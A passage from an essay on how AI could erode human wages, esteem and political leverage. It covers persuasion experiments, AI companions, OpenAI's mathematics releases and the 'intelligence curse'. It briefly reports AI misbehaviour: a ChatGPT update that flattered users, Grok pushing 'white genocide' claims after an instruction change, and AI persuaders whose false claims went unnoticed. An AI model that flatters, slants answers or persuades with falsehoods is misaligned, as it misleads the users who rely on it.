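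One reason people pay for human work is its provenance, or where it came from. Collectors pay far more for an original painting than for a copy that looks the same to them, so they have to rely on trustworthy records. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that without labels, people tend to assume that humans made the pictures they like, even when AI made them. A company selling unlabeled AI pictures could therefore collect money that buyers meant for artists. Honest artists and writers may also come under suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that readers on Amazon can suspect any book, because none comes with proof of who wrote it.

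Chess fans want to know which person plays best, and they can't learn that from watching a computer, even one that plays better. Even if a program could imitate human play perfectly, they would still want to know. Undetectable cheating would be a bigger problem, because fans could no longer tell from the results who was the stronger player. Organisers scan players for electronic devices and sometimes delay broadcasts to stop players from getting help from a computer.

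Someone who hires a lawyer to check a contract is also paying for a person to hold responsible if it goes wrong. That is a reason to hire a human even if the client can't tell who did the checking, as long as the lawyer who signed can be sued or lose her licence. It may not provide much work, though, because one lawyer could sign what a hundred used to write. Trammell told Patel that licensing rules and human-only roles such as judge and juror probably won't last, since more efficient AI-run systems would outcompete systems that kept them. He may be too confident, since several countries have kept juries for centuries even though professional judges could decide cases faster.

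### Chess after the computers won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. No reigning champion has played a serious match against a top program since Vladimir Kramnik lost one in 2006. The audience for human chess grew anyway, helped by the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*, and by the end of 2022 the website Chess.com had over 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are inactive, but far fewer people follow tournaments between programs, which play much better than humans. Programs have also made human games easier to follow by showing spectators who is winning.

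Prize money at the top hasn't grown in the same way. The world championship prize fund was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. The fund varies a lot with the host and sponsors, and leading players now also earn money from online events and streaming, so their total earnings have probably done better than the fund. Roughly 2,000 people have become grandmasters, but chess players commonly estimate that only a few dozen to a hundred can live on prizes and appearance fees. The others mostly coach, write, stream or have another job. Most grandmasters couldn't live on prizes before 1997 either, so computers didn't cause this.

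Chess is also an unusually favourable case for human workers, because spectators never had a practical use for the moves. A hospital that orders a translation of a patient's records needs an accurate text and has little reason to care how the translator ranks against others.

### What people say and what they pay

Most people tell researchers they would pay extra for human work, though no one in the following studies had to pay anything. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay extra for human creative work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-made. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued the same human-labelled picture more highly when they compared it with AI-labelled pictures than with other human-labelled ones.

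In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether people's opinions of AI writing affect what they do. They gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers ChatGPT had written it and let the other half believe Brown had. They stopped the story halfway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Readers who were told ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but their offers of money and work were within 2 per cent of the other group's. Even among the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, being told ChatGPT wrote the story made almost no difference to the offers.

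These readers already wanted to know how the story ended, and nobody saw what they offered. Someone choosing a novel for a friend might care more about the author. But the experiment is still a good reason to be sceptical of the 72.9 per cent figure.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in computer games with 1,025 Americans as designers, buyers or both. Human designers started with a basic game, such as a Tetris-like one, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. A competing AI wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and never tested the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play each new game instead of the basic one, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

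In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. The AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, but by a smaller margin. Both amateurs and professionals had expected to beat the AI.

Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human-designed ones when the games had no labels, and 6.0 cents more when labels showed who had designed them. The gap between those two figures could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Buyers without labels couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They thought an AI game had a 59 per cent chance of being designed by a human, and a human game 58 per cent.

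This is strong evidence against a general willingness to pay extra for human design. It is weaker evidence on whether people would pay extra for particular reasons, because an AI had written the code for every game, the designers were strangers, and buyers played for about a minute and had nothing to keep or show to anyone.

People may behave differently when they buy objects they can keep. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy than if there were many, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. Imas thinks people see AI work as something a company could always reproduce. The exact gap is uncertain, because his essay doesn't give the number of bidders and he told Patel that being the only copy made no difference to AI prints. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026) describes a registered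 trial that should help, in which people bid from a £12 budget for prints and for mugs with poems on them, labelled as human-made or AI-made.

Sales outside experiments are harder to interpret. According to AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025), 14 of the 34 lots drew no qualifying bid or sold for less than the minimum estimate. The most expensive lot, an animation by Refik Anadol, sold for $277,200, but Anadol is a well-known human artist, so the buyer was also paying for who made it.

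### How large the human share could be

Imas expects demand for human work to grow as people get richer. When food became cheap, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on services. He cites research attributing over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He also expects the desire for things others can't have to be especially hard to satisfy.

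Trammell offers a formula that shows how far this could go, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026):

U = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

U is a person's well-being, K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to well-being, while human services can add at most 1. Suppose there is always one unit of human services per person, and prices reflect what an extra unit adds to well-being. When K is 1, people spend 9 per cent of their money on human services. When K is 5 they spend 52 per cent, and when K is 10 they spend 99 per cent. This share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

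Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula, with horses and yurts as K, to predict that people would one day spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. AI could keep inventing new things to buy. Human services also take up time, and Trammell thinks rich people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free.

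Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of the American economy. Imas correctly replies that care, education and hospitality are far larger, but there is no historical evidence of how many people would still choose a human nurse over an equally good robot, because no such robot has existed.

The share doesn't have to be large for workers to do well. Suppose national income is 100 today, including 60 in wages, and AI makes the economy ten times as large.

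| Share of income spent on human work | Total wages | Compared with today's wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | One sixth |
| 5% | 50 | Five sixths |
| 6% | 60 | The same |
| 20% | 200 | More than three times |

If the economy grew tenfold and workers received 5 per cent of national income, total wages would equal half of today's national income, a little less than workers receive now. With a 20 per cent share, workers would be much richer than today, although their share of income would have fallen sharply. If the economy grew a hundredfold, even a 1 per cent share would equal all of today's national income.

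The table assumes that workers receive everything buyers spend on human work, but theatres and clinics also have to pay for buildings and equipment. In American arts, entertainment and recreation, wages are only about half of what the sector adds to the economy. If that were true of all human work, buyers would have to spend about 12 per cent of national income on it, instead of 6 per cent, to keep total wages at 60 per cent. Total wages also don't show how evenly the money is spread. If most of it went to stars, the typical worker could be badly off, like a grandmaster who tries to live on prize money.

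### Workers who depend on owners' tastes

Human workers can't keep their incomes up just by buying from one another, because they also need food and other goods from the automated economy. In the 5 per cent case, wages total 50. If workers spend a fifth of their wages on each other's services, that provides 10, and the other 40 has to come from people who live on capital. If those people lost interest and spent only 20, total wages would fall to 25, because workers would also have less to spend on each other.

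Spending 40 on human work would take a small share of the owners' combined income of 950. But if they saved 80 per cent of that income, like the saving family in the earlier example, they would have only 190 left to spend, and the 40 would be about a fifth of it. Trammell expects such savers to compete for status by investing rather than by employing an entourage. Imas told Patel that owners will save less and consume more if capital becomes so plentiful that its returns fall. If returns stay high, workers will need owners to devote a large share of their spending to human work.

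A reader commenting on Imas's essay warns that if only a few people can afford human services, everyone else will compete to supply them, which would be closer to feudalism than to a prosperous service economy. Domestic service in Britain, which employed more women than any other occupation in 1911, shows how this can look. Employers wanted humans, but there were many applicants, pay was low, and a maid usually needed a written reference from her last employer to get another post. Many women left service when shops, offices and factories offered them better jobs.

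In an automated economy, the alternative to a bad job would have to be a benefit or dividend. If everyone received one, human workers would also have more customers. A hairdresser with 200 clients on modest incomes depends less on any one of them than a personal barber depends on his rich employer.

### What the wage secures

Suppose some readers now pay the translator $30 an hour to translate poems because they like her work and want a person to have done it. She now earns income from their esteem. She also has a role in the sense of participation, which can matter to people even when the task is small. In the games experiment, 81 per cent of designers were at least moderately proud of what they had made, and over 70 per cent were willing to pay for a personal link to their game. But buyers still preferred the AI's games, however proud the designers were of their own.

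A poetry translator's job gives her hardly any influence, because a strike by poetry translators would disrupt only their readers. If all wages were 5 per cent of national income, the government wouldn't lose much revenue from a strike either. A few people with very large audiences, such as chess champions or podcasters, could use their fame in politics, but most human workers would have no such audience.

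Accountability differs from other reasons to keep paying humans because it can give workers some influence over what happens as well as a job. A doctor who must approve an AI system's treatment plan can refuse, and so can a juror who must agree to a conviction. This influence is real only if they have the time and knowledge to judge what they are approving, and if the law continues to require their approval.

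## AI systems win attention, trust and esteem

The poetry translator earns $30 an hour because her readers like her work. If they switched to AI poems, a state benefit could replace that income, but it couldn't make anyone look forward to her next book. In this scenario, everyone's income is safe, but people lose the regard of others.

People's regard for someone takes at least four forms. They give her attention when they spend time watching, reading or listening to her, and affection when they care about her. They trust her judgement when they act on her advice, and esteem her when they admire what she has done. She can have one of these without the others. Someone who embarrasses himself on live television gets attention but not esteem. A family may love a grandmother without trusting her advice on a mortgage. Patients can trust a surgeon they dislike, and many people admire *Ulysses*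 without having read it.

### When an AI's gain is a person's loss

People have limited time to give others attention. Suppose a woman spends an hour every evening talking to an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Her brother loses that hour of her attention if she used to spend it on the phone with him, but not if she used to spend it watching quiz shows. First place is also limited, since only one song can top a chart at a time and a theorem usually brings fame only to whoever proves it first.

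The other kinds of approval are less limited in supply. The woman can grow fond of her companion without loving her brother less. She can trust both her doctor and a chatbot until they disagree and she has to follow one of them. People don't think less of a sprinter because motorbikes are faster, so admiration for a machine reduces their esteem for a person only if they rank the two together.

Even if people prefer the company and entertainment they choose, their choices can hurt others. The woman may prefer what she gets, but her brother had no say in it. Groups can suffer in the same way. A choir with 24 members might need 20 to sing its repertoire. If five of them decide they would rather stay at home with an AI companion, the choir closes, and the other 19 lose their singing and one another's company.

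### Audiences for AI-made culture

So far, companies and hobbyists have produced far more AI-made music than people want to hear. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving over 50,000 wholly AI-made songs a day, about a third of all new deliveries. Deezer had earlier estimated that such songs made up only about 0.5 per cent of plays, and that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, with people using bots to play the songs and collect royalties. If 70 per cent is right, real listening to AI songs came to about 0.15 per cent of all plays. The fraud took royalties from musicians but did not draw listeners away from them.

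A few AI acts did find an audience. That same month, *Walk My Walk* by Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's chart of country song downloads. It needed only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads, but a human act missed out on first place.

Video makers have had more success. In late 2025 Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, found that 278 of 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels showed only low-quality AI videos. Together those channels had 63 billion views. A view can last a few seconds, so we can't tell from this how many hours people spent watching. We also don't know what they would otherwise have watched.

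These figures suggest that a large volume of AI material doesn't automatically win people's attention, though they are about a year old and AI-made music and video have improved since. The volume could still hurt unknown artists, because people have to find them among all the new uploads.

### Company and affection

Many young people already use AI companions. A 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. Nearly a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But 80 per cent of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6 per cent spent less.

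It is harder to establish whether AI companions displace people. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. This shows that people feel better after a conversation, but they might still call fewer friends over the following year.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned each person a text or voice version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation, such as personal or practical. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, roughly three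 times as many said the app had encouraged human contact as said it had replaced it. Those students were judging their own habits, and people who felt harmed may already have deleted the app.

An AI companion also gives approval, which could soften the loss for someone whose friends have stopped calling. It is available at any hour and never gets bored. Its praise is worth less as a sign of achievement, because if it praises everyone's poems, its praise doesn't show that a particular poem is good. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

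### Winning arguments with strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against unusually persuasive people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how much further AI moved it.

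| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved a little, but this could easily be due to chance.

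The AI seems to have won by writing faster. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited, and conversations with more claims changed more minds whether or not the claims were true. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

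In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

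The experiments are better evidence about persuasion than about trust, because nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Other research suggests that knowing it was a machine wouldn't put many people off. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a human. People may therefore trust AI readily but quickly lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

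Canvassers and debaters have the most to lose here, because they try to persuade strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuader the audience already knows may do better. The translator's opinion of a book could still matter more to her friends than 37 claims from a chatbot. But she may not get the chance to give it if her friends consult the chatbot first.

### What mathematicians stood to lose

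Mathematicians care intensely about the esteem of other mathematicians, and in October 2026 an AI system did work that would have earned a person a great deal of it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A program had checked many of the proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no such check, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

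In one manuscript, a model proved a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The medal goes to people, so the model didn't take it from anyone, but nobody can now win one by being first to prove that result.

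Two days later, the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release. Mathematicians had announced the group's founding in September, after an earlier OpenAI result. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association wrote in a statement quoted in The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It said the release did not advance mathematics and called publishing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power instead of scholarship.

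The release did not cut anyone's salary. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that some members worry about their jobs, but the association says it mostly wants to protect things other than pay. Its website emphasises the expertise people build by writing and thinking carefully, and says that students are losing chances to gain deep understanding. A doctoral student needs a problem that is unsolved, worth solving and within her reach. If she spends three years on one and the next release solves it, she may have learned a lot, but she has lost the usual way of showing other mathematicians what she can do.

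Mathematicians could also lose credit for work they have already done, because readers outside the field mostly see the publicity about a result. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that an earlier OpenAI press release made it look as if people had been stuck on a problem, although two recent papers had made progress on it. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit those papers properly, and he blamed the publicity operation.

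Mathematicians also risked losing control over their subject. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians released in June 2026, describes their freedom to set the direction of research as a key strength of the discipline. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted warned that companies with private models could get ahead of everyone else. The group had asked those companies to stop testing advanced problems on such models, but OpenAI continued to do so.

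The objection is weakest where it denies that the release was progress at all. A correct proof is useful to anyone who can follow it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. In September, 25 leading mathematicians had made a more careful argument in an open letter. They called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. On that view, a proof nobody has understood is unfinished, and people still have to explain it and connect it with the rest of mathematics. Similarly, the advisory group called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

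This would leave mathematicians a real role, but it may be temporary, since AI systems may also become better at explaining. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), sees a chance that human mathematical expertise will disappear completely. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the newsletter writer profbachman thinks mathematicians would do better to adapt than to preserve their culture unchanged, for instance by inventing new ways to recognise human contributions.

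Esteem could well survive within human groups, as it has in chess. Mathematicians can keep admiring one another's proofs if they know who wrote them. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics help with this by publicly promising not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI. According to the association's *Members*, 532 of its 808 members had also promised not to use AI in their research. But a chess game matters mainly to the people who play and watch it, while mathematicians hope to discover something new. It may be harder to admire a colleague for rediscovering a theorem that a machine proved last year.

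### Standing without a job

The mathematicians in this dispute still had their jobs. Most people get some of their standing from having a job at all, and they lose that standing as well as their pay when they become unemployed.

In the early 1930s the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. Its people had far more free time and the library had stopped charging, yet they borrowed about half as many books as before. They were also very poor, so hunger and worry could have caused their apathy.

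Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of money in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 people to paid work, the same amount of money without work, or a control group. Paid work improved well-being substantially more than the money alone, and 66 per cent of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay.

Other studies suggest that what people expect of one another matters. Using German survey data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although they had no more to do than before. As pensioners, they were no longer expected to work. In Britain, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people, particularly men, were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed.

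In a world where nobody works, the shame of being jobless should fade, because not having a job would no longer set anyone apart. The worst time would probably be the transition, when some people still have jobs and their neighbours have to explain why they don't. But the refugees benefited from work even though joblessness was normal in the camps, so avoiding shame can't be the only benefit. Work also gave them something to do and a reason to see people. The camps offered few other ways to get either, whereas people in a rich society could join clubs, play sport and look after their families. Pensioners already do these things, although most of them can also look back on a working life, which future generations might never have.

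Lost approval is harder to restore by voting than lost income. A government could pay for the clubs, but it can't order anyone to admire the translator's poems or phone her. Voters can still change the conditions in which people compete for approval, through laws that require labels on AI-made work or limit how companies design AI companions for children.

### When approval turns into power

People who trust an AI system may buy what it recommends and vote as it suggests. The resulting power may go to the system's owner instead of the system, because the owner can change its instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. Its owner, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place, but they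 would find it much harder to notice if a chatbot gave one party's arguments slightly more space.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments could afford the best systems. If both sides in a dispute had equally good systems instead, the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Persuasion that costs almost nothing could also help a small charity that could never afford canvassers, if the companies allow the charity to use their systems this way.

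How much power this gives anyone depends on how many people the AI reaches. Suppose a million people vote and one side leads by 510,000 to 490,000. If an AI talked to all 510,000 of the leading side's voters and changed the vote of one in 50, 10,200 people would switch and the other side would win narrowly. If it reached only a tenth of them, 1,020 would switch and the result would stand. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot for that long. But hundreds of millions of people already choose to consult a chatbot every week. Nobody yet knows whether many short conversations would sustain an effect that mostly fades after one.

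People whose approval AI companies want keep some power. OpenAI and Anthropic have used mathematics to advertise their models, and that works better if mathematicians are impressed. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to give AI companies labour, advice or publicity. Their leverage is limited, because a company can train its models on papers that are already public and may find other mathematicians willing to praise the results.

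Users' affection for an AI can also constrain the company that owns it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had become attached to it complained so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. But OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

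## Governments and armies stop depending on citizens

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because it didn't want to lose paying customers. Governments have a similar reason to listen to people they need, and rulers have often made concessions to prevent strikes, tax revolts and mutinies. If AI did the work, its owners paid most of the taxes and machines did the fighting, people might lose this leverage even if they could still vote.

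In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that institutions that no longer depend on people would lose much of their reason to care about them. They build on an earlier essay in which Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, also argued that money would buy results more easily than ever.

### Why money would buy more power

A rich person who wants to cure a disease or build a rocket has to hire talented people, who are hard to find and recruit even with a lot of money. Investors often can't judge talent in a field they don't know, and the best people may care more about their own projects than about a salary. AI would remove these obstacles. A company could make as many copies of a star researcher as it could pay to run, and the copies would work on whatever the company chose.

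People with talent but no money would lose their main way of changing the world. Laine expects investment funds to start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for human founders, and he expects machines to outdo scientists and writers. He thinks politics may change less, because politicians make the rules and voters will probably want human representatives.

The organisations with the most money and talent don't always win, though. In 2017, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, but a much smaller company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT. If big organisations lose because they are slow or protect their existing products, better staff may not save them. But even a talented newcomer would still have to pay for computing power.

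In Laine's best case, the future resembles a much richer, more unequal and far more static Norway. AI takes the place of oil and gives everyone a very good standard of living, but people without a lot of capital can't affect the wider world. They can still pursue ambitions within their own social circle, such as running the village choir. Powerful families trace their position to the years before AGI, perhaps to an uncle who worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy has almost unchecked power.

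The prediction that society would become static may be wrong. Millidge expects owners of new kinds of capital to displace today's owners, as industrialists displaced the landed aristocracy. But this turnover wouldn't help people who own nothing become owners.

Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would choose to make wealth much more equal. They cite *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which the historian Walter Scheidel attributes the largest falls in inequality to mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. Plague and war would reduce inequality less if machines did the work and the fighting. The Black Death raised wages in much of western Europe because it left too few workers. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the rich heavily during the world wars because they were asking millions of poorer men to fight.

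### How the intelligence curse would work

The intelligence curse takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be poor and badly governed. Drago and Laine expect it to begin in companies, which would stop hiring juniors, then dismiss more senior staff and eventually need few people or none. As wages fell, governments would collect less income tax and rely more on companies that make or use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would treat a large shift towards such taxes as a warning sign.

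If a government no longer depends on its citizens' work, public spending on them stops paying for itself. Parents may still want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay her. Spending on power stations and data centres would bring in more tax and do more for the army than spending on schools. A government that looked after its citizens anyway might fall behind rivals that didn't.

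People would also find it harder to resist. Strikes wouldn't hurt anyone powerful, and surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. An oil state still needs officials and soldiers, and its oil eventually runs out, but AI could replace those officials and soldiers and keep improving.

Rulers could gain by neglecting people, but they also want to stay in power. Drago and Laine accept that governments care about people who can vote them out, even if those people pay no tax. So in a democracy, the curse does its worst damage only if elections stop constraining the government.

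Governments that need people's work haven't always treated them well. Rulers depended on peasants for thousands of years but seldom gave them a vote. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies couldn't run without them, but the authorities can deport a worker who strikes. Workers have leverage only if they can stop work together and employers can't easily replace them. Industrial economies gave more workers this leverage by bringing skilled workers together in cities.

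### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine want governments to avert catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving computer security. They fear that a disaster involving AI would lead governments to put the technology under the control of a few people.

They also want to spread AI widely, at first as tools that make people more productive. Later, each person might have an AI agent that relies on her knowledge and taste, and its earnings would be her taxable income. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, they would ban AI systems from owning assets.

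To democratise institutions, they propose campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures, so that a president or prime minister using AI can't act before anyone has time to object. They also suggest public stakes in automated companies and a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs.

Drago and Laine admit that keeping people productive can only delay the problem, and the delay may now be shorter than they expected. In April 2025 they used figures from the research group METR to estimate that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The length of task that AI could complete was then doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months, which would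 cut the seven years to about four.

The personal agents have a similar weakness. If an agent eventually needs nothing from its owner, its earnings are income from capital, and the government could tax the agent without caring whether the owner was educated or healthy. The democratic reforms don't depend on people being productive, so they are more likely to last, provided governments adopt them in time.

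### Testing the comparison with oil

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that gets most of its income from assets such as oil. Its rulers don't need to tax people much, so they don't have to bargain with taxpayers. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for police to suppress anyone who still objects.

Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared how democratic each country was with the value of its oil exports, relative to the size of its economy, five years earlier. After accounting for income, religion and earlier forms of government, he found that countries that relied more on oil were less democratic. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

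But oil may not have been the cause. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark tells us little about what oil did. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) used records going back as far as 1800 to compare countries with their own past. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

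Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect had changed over time. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil made a move to democracy less likely after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised the industry and prices soared, so the money went to rulers.

If they are right, it matters who collects the income from AI. A government that taxed AI companies heavily could resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If the companies kept most of the money, they would hold the new power. Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that they could cut off a country's access to AI, the equivalent of a strike against the whole country.

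Oil seems to do less damage to countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This protection may not last, though. Venezuela was a democracy dependent on oil for four decades before its elected government began dismantling the checks on its own power.

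### Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo

Government revenue comes partly from natural resources in both Norway, which gets about 30 per cent from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which gets about a third from mining. Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world, while an estimated 73.5 per cent of people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue that comes from resources can't explain this difference, so it is a poor warning sign on its own.

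Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. Voters could watch what happened to the money, and much of it went into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per person. Congo had been a brutally run colony and had fewer than 30 university graduates at independence in 1960. Mobutu Sese Seko then ruled for over 30 years and treated the treasury as his own. The wars that followed left armed groups in control of many mines.

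Drago and Laine cite an estimate that Congo has $24 trillion of minerals still in the ground, or roughly $220,000 per person. These minerals are also worth less to Congo's people than that figure suggests, because somebody has to pay to mine them, whereas Norway's fund already holds shares and bonds.

Norway's example is therefore encouraging for countries that already have good institutions when they start receiving money from AI. But about 70 per cent of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on Norwegians' wages and spending. Norway's democracy has never been tested under a government that could do without its people's work.

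Autocracies with similar resources can also treat people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

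Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, and Omanis got hospitals, but they still can't vote their sultan out. A ruler who didn't need people's work might also give them a good income and no say in government. Drago and Laine doubt even the income would be safe, because a ruler can take it away once AI helps him spot and crush a revolt.

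### Democracy as a concession

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites often gave people the vote to prevent a revolution. Suppose workers can threaten a revolt only one year in five, and will accept the existing order only if it gives them an average of 10 a year. A ruler who pays them 20 in that year and nothing in the other four gives them an average of 4. He could promise to pay 10 every year, but the workers know he will have no reason to pay once the danger has passed. The vote makes the promise more believable because workers can also use it in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

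The ruler could also use force. Industrialisation made force harder to use and more damaging to the economy, because crowds could gather in cities, armies needed ordinary men, and unrest disrupted supply chains. Industrialisation also made the rich less afraid of democracy, because voters could divide an estate among farmers more easily than they could divide a factory, and industrialists benefited from the schools that voters wanted.

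Ben Garfinkel, whom Trammell and Patel cite, argued in 2021 that automation could reverse both changes. Machines could suppress protests, and strikes and draft resistance would become ineffective. The owners would get no return from schools, and voters without wages would have strong reason to demand the owners' capital. The invented figures below illustrate how this could change what an elite prefers.

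| Cost to the elite each year | Industrial economy | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
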